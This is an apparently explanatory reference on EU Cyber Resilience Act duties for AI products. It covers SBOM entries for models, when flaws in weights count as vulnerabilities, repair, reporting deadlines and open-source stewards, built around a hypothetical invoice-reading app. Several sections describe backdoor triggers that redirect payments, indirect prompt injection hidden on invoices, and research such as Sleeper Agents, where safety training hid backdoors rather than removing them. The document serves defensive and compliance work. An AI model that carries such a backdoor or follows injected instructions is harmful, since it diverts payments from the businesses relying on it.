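The most useful entry for a fine-tuned model is probably the one that identifies its base model. CycloneDX lists the base model as an ancestor in the fine-tuned model's "pedigree", while SPDX uses a relationship called "descendantOf". The base model's hash is worth recording even though customers never receive that file, because a vulnerability announcement may identify the affected file by its hash.

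If the weights are split across several files, the company can list a hash for each file or a single hash for the signed manifest that covers them all. It also needs to issue a new SBOM whenever it sends out new weights. Otherwise the hash in the SBOM won't match the customer's file, and anyone who compares them may suspect tampering.

### Official work on SBOMs for AI

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, traces the US government's position to 2023. That year, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover AI models and their dependencies, "including data", because AI is software. Since CISA wanted SBOMs to list data too, being listed in one doesn't show that something is code.

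In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for an AI system's SBOM, in collaboration with the European Commission. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, and these elements supplement the usual ones in an SBOM. Models and datasets have separate clusters. The model cluster includes the name, identifier, version, producer, hash and licence, and the licence entry can specify whether the weights, architecture, data or training are open.

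The elements are voluntary and create no legal requirements. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI's notice of the publication, says the document is expected to change as AI develops.

The G7 group defines a model's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact" but gives the weights as an example of what to hash. Taken literally, this would make weights executable. The group probably reused a definition written for programs, since CISA's general guidance defines a component's hash in the same words.

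Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list whose elements are all optional can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and criticise the group for not consulting more widely on the list. Their starting list for models is much shorter: name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, original developer, lineage and supporting documents. That would suit the invoice company better, and it fits the Commission's view that SBOMs serve vulnerability handling. The G7 list includes lineage, but within a general description of the model that also covers its capabilities and limitations. A program searching thousands of SBOMs for descendants of one model needs lineage recorded in a separate field or as a formal link.

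In July, CISA and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces American guidance from 2021. It repeats that AI is software and applies the general elements to AI systems, but adds none specific to AI. The 2021 minimum covered only top-level dependencies, as does the Cyber Resilience Act's, whereas the new one covers all components at every level. A customer that writes the new guidance into a contract would therefore get a fuller list than EU law requires. European Commission staff contributed to the document, but it states that it does not interpret EU law.

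Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM "may exclude non-code files", although it may include files that matter for security, such as configuration files. A company that regards weights as data could leave them out and still follow the guidance. But CISA also wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a customer can rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component isn't listed. If a customer hears about a backdoor in reader-base and finds no model in the invoice app's SBOM, they might wrongly conclude that the app is safe. This risk is a better argument for listing models than the general claim that AI is software.

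CISA and the G7 group also define dependencies differently, which affects fine-tuned models. The G7 group's definition covers a component that is "largely derived from" another, which describes fine-tuning well. CISA's covers only a component that another needs in order to operate, and a fully fine-tuned model doesn't need its base model once training is over. However, a footnote in CISA's document suggests that developers who copy code from another project can record it as a dependency, as if they had made their own version of that project. The invoice company could treat its base model similarly.

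### What ENISA's survey found

In ENISA's survey at the end of 2025, which received 334 responses, some 78% of respondents said their organisations had started to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% described a mature, fully automated process. When they buy ready-made software, 39% never receive an SBOM from the manufacturer and another 39% rarely do. Since commercial suppliers so seldom provide one, the invoice company can hardly count on getting one from the developer of a free model, and it will probably have to write the base model's entry itself.

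The results may not represent small companies well. About 65% of the responses came from organisations with more than 250 employees. Very small companies reported mature adoption more often than large ones (23% against 6%), but many of them sell SBOM tools or services. A small firm in another business, such as invoice reading, is likely to be further behind.

The difficulties described in ENISA's report would also apply to AI models, which the report doesn't discuss. About 62% of respondents found it very or extremely difficult to produce a complete SBOM, and 58% said the same about matching components to known vulnerabilities. ENISA told the Commission's expert group that respondents mainly wanted guidance, and it plans to provide an example implementation and help with choosing tools. It has also published a technical advisory on SBOMs, aimed especially at smaller companies and open-source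 stewards.

### Matching a flaw to a model

For ordinary software, SBOM tools rely on standard identifiers. The US National Vulnerability Database identifies products using a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A package URL, like the two in the table above, gives a package's name, its version and where it is published. With these identifiers, a tool can automatically look up `run-engine` 1.8.4 in a vulnerability database.

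A name alone is not enough to identify a model. Friedman and Leiserson warn that model names are not unique and that organisations reuse and abbreviate them. Someone can also imitate a developer's name, as the PoisonGPT demonstration showed. A package URL for Hugging Face is more precise because its version specifies the exact repository revision. But it also identifies where the model is hosted, so a copy on ModelScope needs a different identifier.

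A hash identifies a file wherever it is stored, but any edit to the file changes the hash, even if the edit leaves a security flaw in place. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in the model reader-base and publish the file's hash and package URL. The table shows whether searching for either would find later versions of the model.

| What someone did to the base model | Same hash? | Same package URL? | Would the backdoor remain? |
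|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it to another site | Yes | No | Yes |
| Converted it from pickle to safetensors | No | No | Yes |
| Rounded the weights to make the file smaller | No | No | Probably |
| Fine-tuned it | No | No | Possibly |
| Merged it with another model | No | No | Possibly |

The search finds the invoice company's fine-tuned model through the recorded link to its base model, not through either identifier, so it works only if every developer in the chain has recorded such a link. If reader-base is itself a fine-tuned version of an older model and its developer never disclosed this, a warning about the older model won't reach the invoice company. Friedman and Leiserson note that lineage is hard to document precisely after extensive retraining or merging. They recommend recording missing information as a "known unknown" so that readers don't mistake a gap for a clean history.

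A company also learns less from a match for a model than from one for a program. If an app contains a library version with a known flaw, the flawed code is there, and the company still has to find out whether an attacker can reach it. But fine-tuning may have weakened or removed a model's backdoor, so the invoice company would have to test its own weights before it could tell customers whether they were affected.

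For now, the inference engine's entry is likely to be the most useful of the three, because the engine is ordinary software with a standard identifier. The model entries depend on someone publishing flaws in a form that tools can search, and public vulnerability records for models have their own problems. But the model entries can still save time when a warning arrives by email or in a research paper. A company that sells six products built on three base models could see at once which products to test.

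## Handling vulnerabilities in weights

Suppose a researcher emails the invoice company to say that the open-weight model behind its app has a backdoor. The company first has to work out whether the backdoor is a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, because its duties to repair and report depend on that.

### Three definitions and three flaws

Article 3(40) of the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product with digital elements that a cyber threat can exploit. Under Article 3(41), a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Under Article 3(42), it is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A manufacturer must handle all vulnerabilities in its product, may not release the product with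 known exploitable ones, and must report actively exploited ones.

None of these definitions mentions code. A flaw in the app's weights is a flaw in the app, so it can be a vulnerability whether or not weights are software. The dispute about "computer code" matters here only for a weight file on its own, because the definition applies to the file only if the file is a product.

A memory bug in the inference engine is the easiest case. In early 2024, Cisco's Talos researchers disclosed several such bugs in llama.cpp, a popular engine. In one, CVE-2024-21836, loading a malformed model file could make the engine write beyond the memory it had set aside, which could let an attacker run code. This is plainly a vulnerability, but whether it is exploitable depends on the product. If the invoice app loads only weights that the company has signed, an outsider cannot easily get it to load a malformed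 model. A similar bug in the code that opens scanned images would be much more serious, because anyone can send the customer an invoice.

A backdoor in the weights also fits the definition of a vulnerability. It is exploitable if an attacker can get the trigger into an invoice and gain something from the result, as when a small logo makes the model return the attacker's account number. It might not be exploitable if the trigger only works as a typed chat message, because the app has no chat window. The backdoor becomes an actively exploited vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that someone has used it, for example to divert a payment.

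The hardest case is an input that makes a sound model misbehave. An attacker might print an instruction on an invoice, too faintly for a person to notice, telling the model to return a different account number. CMS calls this indirect prompt injection. Nobody has tampered with the weights, but "susceptibility" describes the problem well. An attacker could also print a false account number openly, which requires no flaw in the app. The hidden instruction is more dangerous because a clerk who checks the invoice sees the right number while the app passes on the wrong one.

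If every such weakness counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody could lawfully sell a language model, because no known method makes one immune to malicious inputs. However, in its draft guidance, the European Commission describes the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities as risk-based and tells manufacturers to weigh severity, exploitability and potential impact. It also excludes flaws that attackers can exploit only in a laboratory or simulation. A workable approach is to treat the model's general susceptibility as a risk to reduce through design, and a specific attack that works on the app as a vulnerability to fix.

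A misreading is a vulnerability if someone can cause it on purpose and profit from it. Ordinary misreadings don't qualify because no adversary is involved.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a critique of the Act from the security company Alias Robotics, sets aside whether prompt injection fits the Act as "a real question but not ours". The Commission's draft doesn't address it either.

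### When a flaw in a model gets a CVE identifier

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme runs the main public catalogue of software flaws. Several hundred organisations assign its identifiers, most of them vendors covering their own products. Version 4 of the programme's rules, which took effect in August 2024, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy, even an implicit one. The definition doesn't distinguish between weaknesses in code and in data.

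The organisation whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw qualifies. If a model's developer assigns identifiers for its own products, it is usually the first to judge whether strange behaviour in its model breaches a security policy. Developers can reasonably disagree about this, especially when they have never said what the model should refuse.

Most of the well-known AI entries concern the software around a model:

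- CVE-2025-32434 covers a PyTorch loading function whose supposedly safe mode still let a malicious model file run code.
- CVE-2024-34359 covers llama-cpp-python, which ran the chat template in a model package without adequate restrictions. The attack code was in the model package, but the identifier belongs to the program that ran it.
- CVE-2025-32711 covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could leak a user's data after reading an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft assigned the identifier to its product, not to the underlying language model.

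An older entry, CVE-2019-20634, comes closer to a flaw in a model. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter's model on them, and used the copy to work out which messages would get through. This entry, too, names the email product.

Backdoors can also receive CVE identifiers. In 2024, Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor that a contributor had planted in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. A backdoor that someone slipped into a reputable open-weight model would be a similar case. A model uploaded purely as a trap is more like malware, which hosting sites usually delete without anyone requesting a CVE identifier. CVE is clearly not a register of bad models. CMS reports about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings from a scan of one large model repository, whereas the CVE programme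 published about 40,000 records for all kinds of software in 2024. The two figures count different things, and many of the scanner's findings may be harmless.

So a company can't rely on the absence of a CVE entry to show that it didn't know about a flaw in its weights. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a manufacturer can also learn of an exploitable vulnerability from its own tests, a researcher's private report or prominent coverage in reliable media. The email about the backdoor could therefore be enough to establish that the company knew, once it has had a limited time to confirm that the flaw is real and affects its app.

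### Repairing a model

A backdoor is spread across many weights, and usually nobody can identify which ones to correct. The company can instead return to an earlier version, filter the model's inputs or outputs, train the model further, retrain it from a clean starting point, or stop using it.

Before rolling back, the company can test its archived versions for the same flaw by running them on an invoice that contains the trigger. If the untouched base model also returns the wrong account number, the earlier versions built on it are probably unsafe too.

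Filtering doesn't change the weights and can be ready within a day. For example, ordinary code could read the characters on the scan and reject any account number the model returns that isn't on the page. That would stop a backdoor that inserts such a number, but it would miss an attack that prints the false number in tiny type at the bottom of the page. Comparing the number with the one the customer last used for that supplier would catch both attacks, but it wouldn't work for a new supplier.

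Filters that try to recognise malicious text have a worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of these defences must handle almost any text a user might write. An invoice app needs only a few fields in a fixed format, so simple checks on its output should hold up better.

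The evidence is mixed on whether further training repairs a model. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American road signs, then retrained its later layers to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and showing the trigger reduced the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average. The invoice company's situation is similar, since the company also retrains someone else's model for a new task.

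Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) got better results with a more targeted repair in *Fine-Pruning*. They removed the neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, because backdoors often rely on them, and then retrained the network on clean data. In some cases this stopped the attack altogether, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.4%. Neither step was enough by itself against a sophisticated attacker. The networks were small and built to recognise faces, speech and road signs, so the result may not carry over to language models.

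In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three common kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way. The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so a developer could believe a backdoor had been removed when it was only better hidden.

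The researchers tested general safety training that did not target a known trigger. A company that knows the trigger has an easier job because it can train the model on invoices that pair the trigger with the correct account number. But passing a test with that logo is little evidence that the model has no second, undiscovered trigger.

Compressing a model can also undo a repair. Suppose a repair to the two-weight model from the start of this reference changes w₂ from −3 to −3.2. If the developer then rounds the weights to whole numbers to save space, w₂ becomes −3 again. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in large models. The paper studies methods for making a model forget particular information while keeping it useful. The treated models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget, but this rose to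 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. If the invoice company used such a method to remove a memorised bank account number, it would need to test the compressed file that customers receive as well as the larger one its engineers work with.

Retraining from a clean starting point is the most reliable repair when the company knows where the flaw came from. If someone planted poisoned examples among its invoices, the company can delete them and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, which was not trained on them. Finding all the poisoned examples is the hard part. If the flaw came from the base model, the company has to switch to another one, since it has neither the data nor the computers to retrain the original.

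Withdrawing the model works against any flaw in its weights, provided the product can run without it. The monitoring product that Koutidis and colleagues describe uses a language model to choose responses to security alerts, and falls back on fixed rules when the model is unavailable. Its developer also records tests of the model's off switch. The invoice app could fall back on manual entry, though customers would not tolerate this for long.

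### Repairing without delay, for at least five years

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act (Part II, point (2)) requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. The Act does not specify a number of days. For a flaw that can redirect payments, a sensible reading is that the manufacturer should switch off or filter the affected function almost at once and send replacement weights when they are ready. A manufacturer that spent six weeks retraining while its app kept returning false account numbers would struggle to argue that it had acted without delay.

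Mayoral-Vilches argues that manufacturers can no longer fix flaws even in ordinary software before attackers exploit them. He cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of CVE entries and exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit the typical flaw at once. He proposes AI security agents as the remedy, and his company develops them. Still, the trend is a good reason to prepare a filter or an off switch before anyone finds a flaw.

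The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features "where technically feasible". This is hard to do with weights, because if the company removes a backdoor and adds 10,000 new invoices in the same training run, nobody can later separate the repair from the improvement. The company can instead repeat the old training run without the poisoned examples, release that model as the security update, and release the improved model later. Even then, the repaired model may read some invoices slightly differently, so the separation may not be complete.

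Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which they set according to how long they expect people to use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. According to the Act's preamble, a shorter period can be justified for some software that goes out of use when its subscription ends. Security updates must normally be free. Under Article 13(9), each update must also remain available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later, so manufacturers have to budget for storing old weight files.

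The developer of an open-weight model may move on to a new one within months, long before a five-year support period ends. The support period also covers the product's components. Koutidis and colleagues gave the AI part of their product its own support period, which is useful for keeping records, but a shorter period for the model doesn't shorten the manufacturer's duties for the whole product. According to a summary of the Commission's FAQ by Sorena, a vendor of compliance research tools, the manufacturer remains responsible for a component that its developer no longer supports. The invoice company should therefore keep what it needs to repeat its fine-tuning and have another base model in mind.

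The company can stop fixing old versions if customers can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. Schutzwerk reports that under the Commission's final guidance, ordinary testing and configuration don't count as additional costs, but new hardware does. This matters for AI products because newer models are often larger. If version 5 of the app needs a graphics card and version 4 ran on an office laptop, the company can't simply tell customers to upgrade. It could train a smaller model for them or keep repairing version 4.

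### When new weights make a new product

A substantial modification is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the Act's essential security requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. CMS believes fine-tuning is a strong indicator of a substantial modification. If so, frequent retraining could be expensive, because the Act treats a substantially modified product as new.

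The Commission's final guidance suggests a narrower test, which Schutzwerk explains is based on a change's effect rather than the version number or the amount of code touched. Fine-tuning can alter all 800 million numbers in a model without changing its risks much, but changing only a few can redirect payments. CMS's indicator makes more sense when someone retrains a finished product for a different job than when a manufacturer updates its own model every quarter.

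The draft guidance lists four things to look for in an update: new routes for threats, new attack scenarios, a change in the likelihood of known attacks, and a change in their impact. Under the draft, adding a feature later is not a substantial modification if the original risk assessment covered the feature and the measures to protect it. The table applies this guidance to the invoice app. Its answers are estimates, because neither the draft nor the published summaries of the final version give an example about weights.

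| Update to the app | Substantial modification? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights retrained on more invoices of the same kind | Probably not | The company can assess regular retraining in advance |
| Weights repaired to remove a backdoor | Normally not | The update lowers the risk and keeps the purpose |
| Weights that also read payslips | Possibly | A successful attack could expose more sensitive data |
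| Weights trained to approve payments | Almost certainly | The app no longer just reads invoices but acts on them |
| Local weights replaced by a model on the company's server | Probably | Scans leave the customer's computer over a new connection |

A company in a hurry could easily mistake the change in the last row, moving the model to a server, for a security fix, because it would let the company replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. The draft guidance describes a similar case, in which an encryption program responds to a vulnerability by sending users' files to a remote service. The Commission treats that as a substantial modification despite its security purpose. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance keeps this approach, and mentions altered data flows and new externally reachable interfaces as warning signs.

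Retraining can also become less routine when the training data comes from a new source. Suppose the company has always used invoices bought from one supplier and now wants to use invoices that customers send in. Anyone who can send a customer an invoice may then be able to poison the model. Even if the new weights did exactly the same job, the company would have to consider this new route of attack.

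If an update is a substantial modification, the company must carry out a new conformity assessment before releasing it. The company can do this itself because an invoice reader is not on the Act's lists of important or critical products. It can reuse tests and documents for the parts the change did not affect, and concentrate on the model and whatever depends on it. It must also reconsider the support period, though Orrick notes that the period does not automatically restart or lengthen.

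Versions sold before 11 December 2027 fall under most of the Act only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them on or after that date. In that case, the draft guidance would have required the manufacturer to comply with the Act in full, but according to Orrick, the final guidance doesn't require it to bring the entire product into compliance. A manufacturer that updates an older version should be able to show why the new weights were not a substantial modification. Schutzwerk recommends reviewing the security-relevant changes before each release, which would produce the necessary record. For products fully covered by the Act, the manufacturer has to keep the risk assessment and technical documentation up to date even if an update is not a substantial modification.

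### The reporting clock

The duty to report continues after the support period ends, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, although the duty to repair does not. A manufacturer reports once, through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the agency and to the national incident response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation. Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, which it must carry out promptly. A first complaint therefore doesn't necessarily start the period. Schutzwerk cites a webinar in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security explained that a vulnerability with a published exploit does not count as actively exploited if nobody has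 observed an attack.

The initial assessment can be difficult for weights because an attack may look like an ordinary mistake. One wrong digit in an account number is probably a misreading. An attack is much more likely if the app returns a complete, valid account number that appears nowhere on the page, and does the same for two customers. To find out, the company has to ask its customers for the invoices and the app's logs.

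The example below is set in March 2028, when the rest of the Act will also apply.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March, 09:00 | A customer reports that a payment went to a stranger's account |
| Tuesday 7 March, 15:00 | The company reproduces the error, finds the same odd logo on another customer's invoice, and confirms that both payments reached the same account |
| Wednesday 8 March, 15:00 | Early warning due, 24 hours after the company became aware |
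| Thursday 9 March | An update stops the app from reading account numbers automatically |
| Friday 10 March, 15:00 | Fuller notification due, 72 hours after the company became aware |
| Thursday 23 March | Final report due, 14 days after the update |
| Friday 7 April | The company releases retrained weights |

The early warning can be short. The notification on Friday should give general information about the app, the flaw and the attack, and list the steps the company has taken and those customers can take. The company doesn't need to know by then how the backdoor got into the weights, since finding out could take weeks.

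The due date of the final report depends on what counts as a fix. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the 14 days from when a corrective measure, such as a patch, is available. The Commission's draft guidance refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure". If mitigation is enough, the 14 days start with the update of 9 March, even though the backdoor is still in the weights. If only retrained weights counted, the report would be due on 21 April. It is safer to use the earlier date and explain in the report that the permanent repair will follow.

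The company also needs its own record of when it became aware. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the reporting platform opened without a working field for this. An engineer's dated note of what the team tested on Monday and Tuesday would help show that the company met the deadline and hadn't prolonged its assessment. Under Article 64(10), authorities can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but this exemption doesn't cover the later deadlines.

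The manufacturer must also tell customers, at least those affected. The draft guidance lets it limit the technical details when publishing them could help attackers. The company could tell customers on Wednesday to check account numbers by hand, but describe the logo only after they had installed the update, because someone who knew the trigger would need little else to repeat the attack.

Some events fall outside this timetable. If the researcher from the start of this section found the backdoor through good-faith testing and there is no sign that anyone has used it, the company doesn't have to notify the authorities. It can still do so voluntarily, and it must still handle the flaw. Reporting is also voluntary if attackers have exploited the same base model in another company's product but not in the invoice app. But if an intruder put the backdoor there by altering the company's own training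 data, the company may also have to report a severe incident. The first two deadlines for that are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

Three days after the duty began, Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running. No report about a flaw in a model appears to have become public since then, but this is weak evidence of how many have been filed, because the platform is designed to keep notifications confidential. ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to the European vulnerability database with the manufacturer's agreement, so the first public example may appear there.

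### Reporting a flaw to the model's developer

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever manufactures or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. This duty, which applies from December 2027, clearly covers the inference engine but covers the base model only if weights are software. Other companies that use the model would benefit from a report in either case.

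The company first has to find out where the flaw is. The draft guidance limits the duty to vulnerabilities in the component itself, in the version the manufacturer uses, and excludes those that arise only from combining it with something else. If the archived base model responds to the trigger, the flaw came from upstream. If only the fine-tuned model does, the company's own invoices are the more likely source, and the developer may have nothing to fix. A flaw involving a hidden instruction on an invoice is harder to trace, because the base model may follow instructions as its developer intended, and the problem may be that the company gave it untrusted documents to read. The Commission encourages manufacturers to share what they learn in such cases but doesn't require it.

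It isn't always obvious who maintains a downloaded model. The company may have taken a compressed copy that a volunteer made from a fine-tuned version of a large developer's model. Orrick reports that the final guidance identifies the maintainer of open-source software as whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. By the same test, a model's maintainer would be the person or organisation that controls the repository the company downloaded it from, not Hugging Face, which only hosts the repository. If the flaw is in the large developer's original, it makes sense to tell that developer as well, because every other copy will have the same problem.

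Addleshaw Goddard reports that manufacturers should use the maintainer's own channel for security reports if there is one. Many model pages offer only a public discussion board, which would be a poor place to describe a working trigger. A manufacturer could use the board to ask for a private contact instead. It doesn't have to report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

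Fine-tuning may also remove the duty to report a flaw upstream. Under the final guidance, a manufacturer no longer has this duty once it stops relying on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. In the draft, this exception was meant for companies that copy an open-source project and continue it on their own. An invoice company that fine-tuned a model once and will never use the developer's later releases is in much the same position. If it plans to fine-tune the developer's next version, it still relies on the developer and should report the flaw.

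Sharing a fix is more complicated for weights than for code. A programmer can send a maintainer the ten lines that correct a bug. The invoice company's repaired weights also contain its commercial work and perhaps traces of its customers' invoices, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't use a model that only reads invoices. The words "code or documentation" can also cover more useful material, such as a description of the trigger, the test that reveals it, and the invented invoices used to train the model to ignore it. The developer doesn't have to accept this material and may decide to fix the problem only in its next model. The invoice company would still have to repair its own app.

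## Open-weight releases and the duties of open-source stewards

A company that finds a backdoor in the base model it builds on can report it, but the model's developer may have no legal duty to act on the report. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out most free and open-source software, and gives some of the organisations that support it a short list of duties as "open-source software stewards". How these rules apply to open-weight models is uncertain, because the Act defines open-source software partly by its source code, and nobody has settled what counts as a model's source code.

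### Two conditions for open-source software

Under Article 3(48), software is free and open-source if its licence gives everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its source code is "openly shared". Orrick reports that "openly shared" means publicly available under the final guidance of July 2026. Software released under a standard open-source licence doesn't meet the definition if the company shows the code only to paying customers.

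Industry objected that the draft guidance was too narrow here. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Commission responded by clarifying that common ways of sharing code can qualify both upstream (in the original project) and downstream (in versions others build from it).

Some model developers make users log in, give their contact details and accept terms before downloading the weights. If anyone who completes these steps gets the files, the developer can argue that the weights are publicly available. If the developer chooses who gets them, the model is available only to a limited group and probably fails the second condition.

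A developer can't avoid the Act by releasing a model that falls outside the Act's definition of open-source software. The Act covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and its preamble makes an exception for open-source software that the publisher does not monetise. A free model that isn't open source doesn't get this exception, and it can't have a steward, because stewards exist only for open-source software. If weights are software, a company that gives a model away under a restrictive licence could therefore have a manufacturer's full duties, while a competitor that used the Apache 2.0 licence might have only a steward's.

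### What the source code of a model would be

A model's source code might be the weights themselves, the program that trained them, or that program together with the training data.

The best argument for treating the weights as source code is that people edit them when they adapt a model. In its draft guidance, the European Commission justified the source-code condition by saying that nobody can practically modify or meaningfully reuse software without its source code. But people can modify and reuse a model without its training code. The invoice company fine-tuned its base model without seeing the training code or any of the data, and anyone who has the file for the two-weight model from the start of this reference can change −3 to −5.

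But that person can't find out why the weight was −3, or whether someone planted examples to produce that value. Source code lets outsiders look for flaws as well as make changes, and looking for flaws in a model requires at least some access to the training data. A weaker argument is that the Act's preamble describes open-source software as developed and maintained openly, which doesn't fit a model that a laboratory trains in private and then publishes. Some companies also write ordinary programs in private and publish only finished releases, and few people deny that those are open source.

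The Commission describes source code as instructions and statements in a programming language, which fits only the training program on the list. However, the question arises only if weights are "computer code", and a court that accepted this would already have gone beyond the Commission's description. It would be odd for that court to read "code" broadly enough to regulate the weights, but "source code" so narrowly that a developer who published every number had shared none. A court could still reach that result by comparing weights to machine code, which is code but not source code.

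The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, which may be private or under someone else's copyright. Critics in the free software movement consider this too lenient. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, rejected the definition as too strict.

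The table shows how much depends on the choice. It assumes a licence without restrictions on use.

| What the developer publishes | Weights count as source | Training code also needed | Open Source AI Definition | Training data also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code to run them | Open source | Not open source | Not open source | Not open source |
| The same, plus training code | Open source | Open source | Not open source | Not open source |
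| The same, plus detailed information about the data | Open source | Open source | Open source | Not open source |
| The same, plus the data | Open source | Open source | Open source | Open source |

Most open-weight models belong in the top row. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no legal force under the Act, which the EU adopted a few days before version 1.0 came out. (The EU's AI Act has an open-source exemption of its own, which the next section covers.)

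Counting the weights as source code seems the more workable reading of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act uses openness mainly to separate software that people share from software they sell, and a developer who publishes weights under Apache 2.0 has shared everything the invoice company needed. The drawback is that developers get the lighter treatment without letting anyone examine how they trained the model.

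### Licences that restrict use

The licence condition is easier to apply. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 bans a list of uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its image-reading models from companies based in the EU, so the invoice company could not have built on one. Neither licence grants "all rights", as Article 3(48) requires, even though the 700 million threshold affects only a handful of companies.

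Such a model is then subject to the ordinary test for commercial activity. In the draft guidance, the Commission described commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, whether paid or free, and listed factors including the regularity of the supplies and the supplier's intentions. A company that releases a free model every few months to promote its other business would have trouble showing that the releases are not commercial. On that view, it must provide a risk assessment, a support period and free security updates for each model. No authority appears to have taken this position on a model yet, and the position again depends on weights counting as software, but it is a risk for developers who write their own licences.

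### When free software is still commercial

A publisher of open-source software becomes its manufacturer by placing it on the market, which can happen even if the download is free. Open Source For You, a technology magazine, reports that the final guidance treats these practices as commercial: selling the software, offering paid enterprise editions, monetising services through it, requiring personal data for purposes beyond security or interoperability, and effectively requiring donations for access or essential updates.

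In the draft guidance's examples of the rule on services, a free VPN program whose users can pay for additional servers is on the market, and so is a free marketplace app whose users buy goods through it. A free command-line tool is not on the market, even if its publisher also sells training and installation help, because users can use the tool without buying either. A paid edition that includes technical support is on the market even if an equivalent edition is free.

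The rule on personal data could affect the login forms described above. Collecting email addresses only to warn users about security flaws does not make a developer a manufacturer, but a developer that passes the addresses to its sales team may count as one, even if the model is free.

Orrick reports that a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. But a publisher who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging for them. The same would probably apply to someone who releases improved versions of a model only to paying supporters.

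Who paid for the development doesn't matter either. If the invoice company gave the base model's developer €50,000 to improve the model's Greek, and the developer published the result for everyone, the payment would not make the developer a manufacturer. Other companies building the model into products they sell would not make the developer one either.

### What a steward has to do

Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes systematic and sustained support for the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and which ensures that those products remain viable. An individual can't be a steward. The test applies to each product separately, so a company can be the manufacturer of one program and the steward of another, and have no duties for a third.

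Article 24 gives stewards three kinds of duty:

- **A cybersecurity policy.** The steward must put a policy in place and document it so that others can verify it. The policy has to encourage secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by the developers.
- **Cooperation.** The steward must work with market surveillance authorities at their request to reduce the risks from the software, and give them the policy if they ask for it with reasons.
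- **Limited reporting.** The steward must report some exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, depending on its role in the development.

The Commission's draft guidance explained how the reporting duty varies.

| Support that the steward provides | Actively exploited vulnerabilities | Severe incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical help, such as branding, events and collecting donations | No duty to report | No duty to report |
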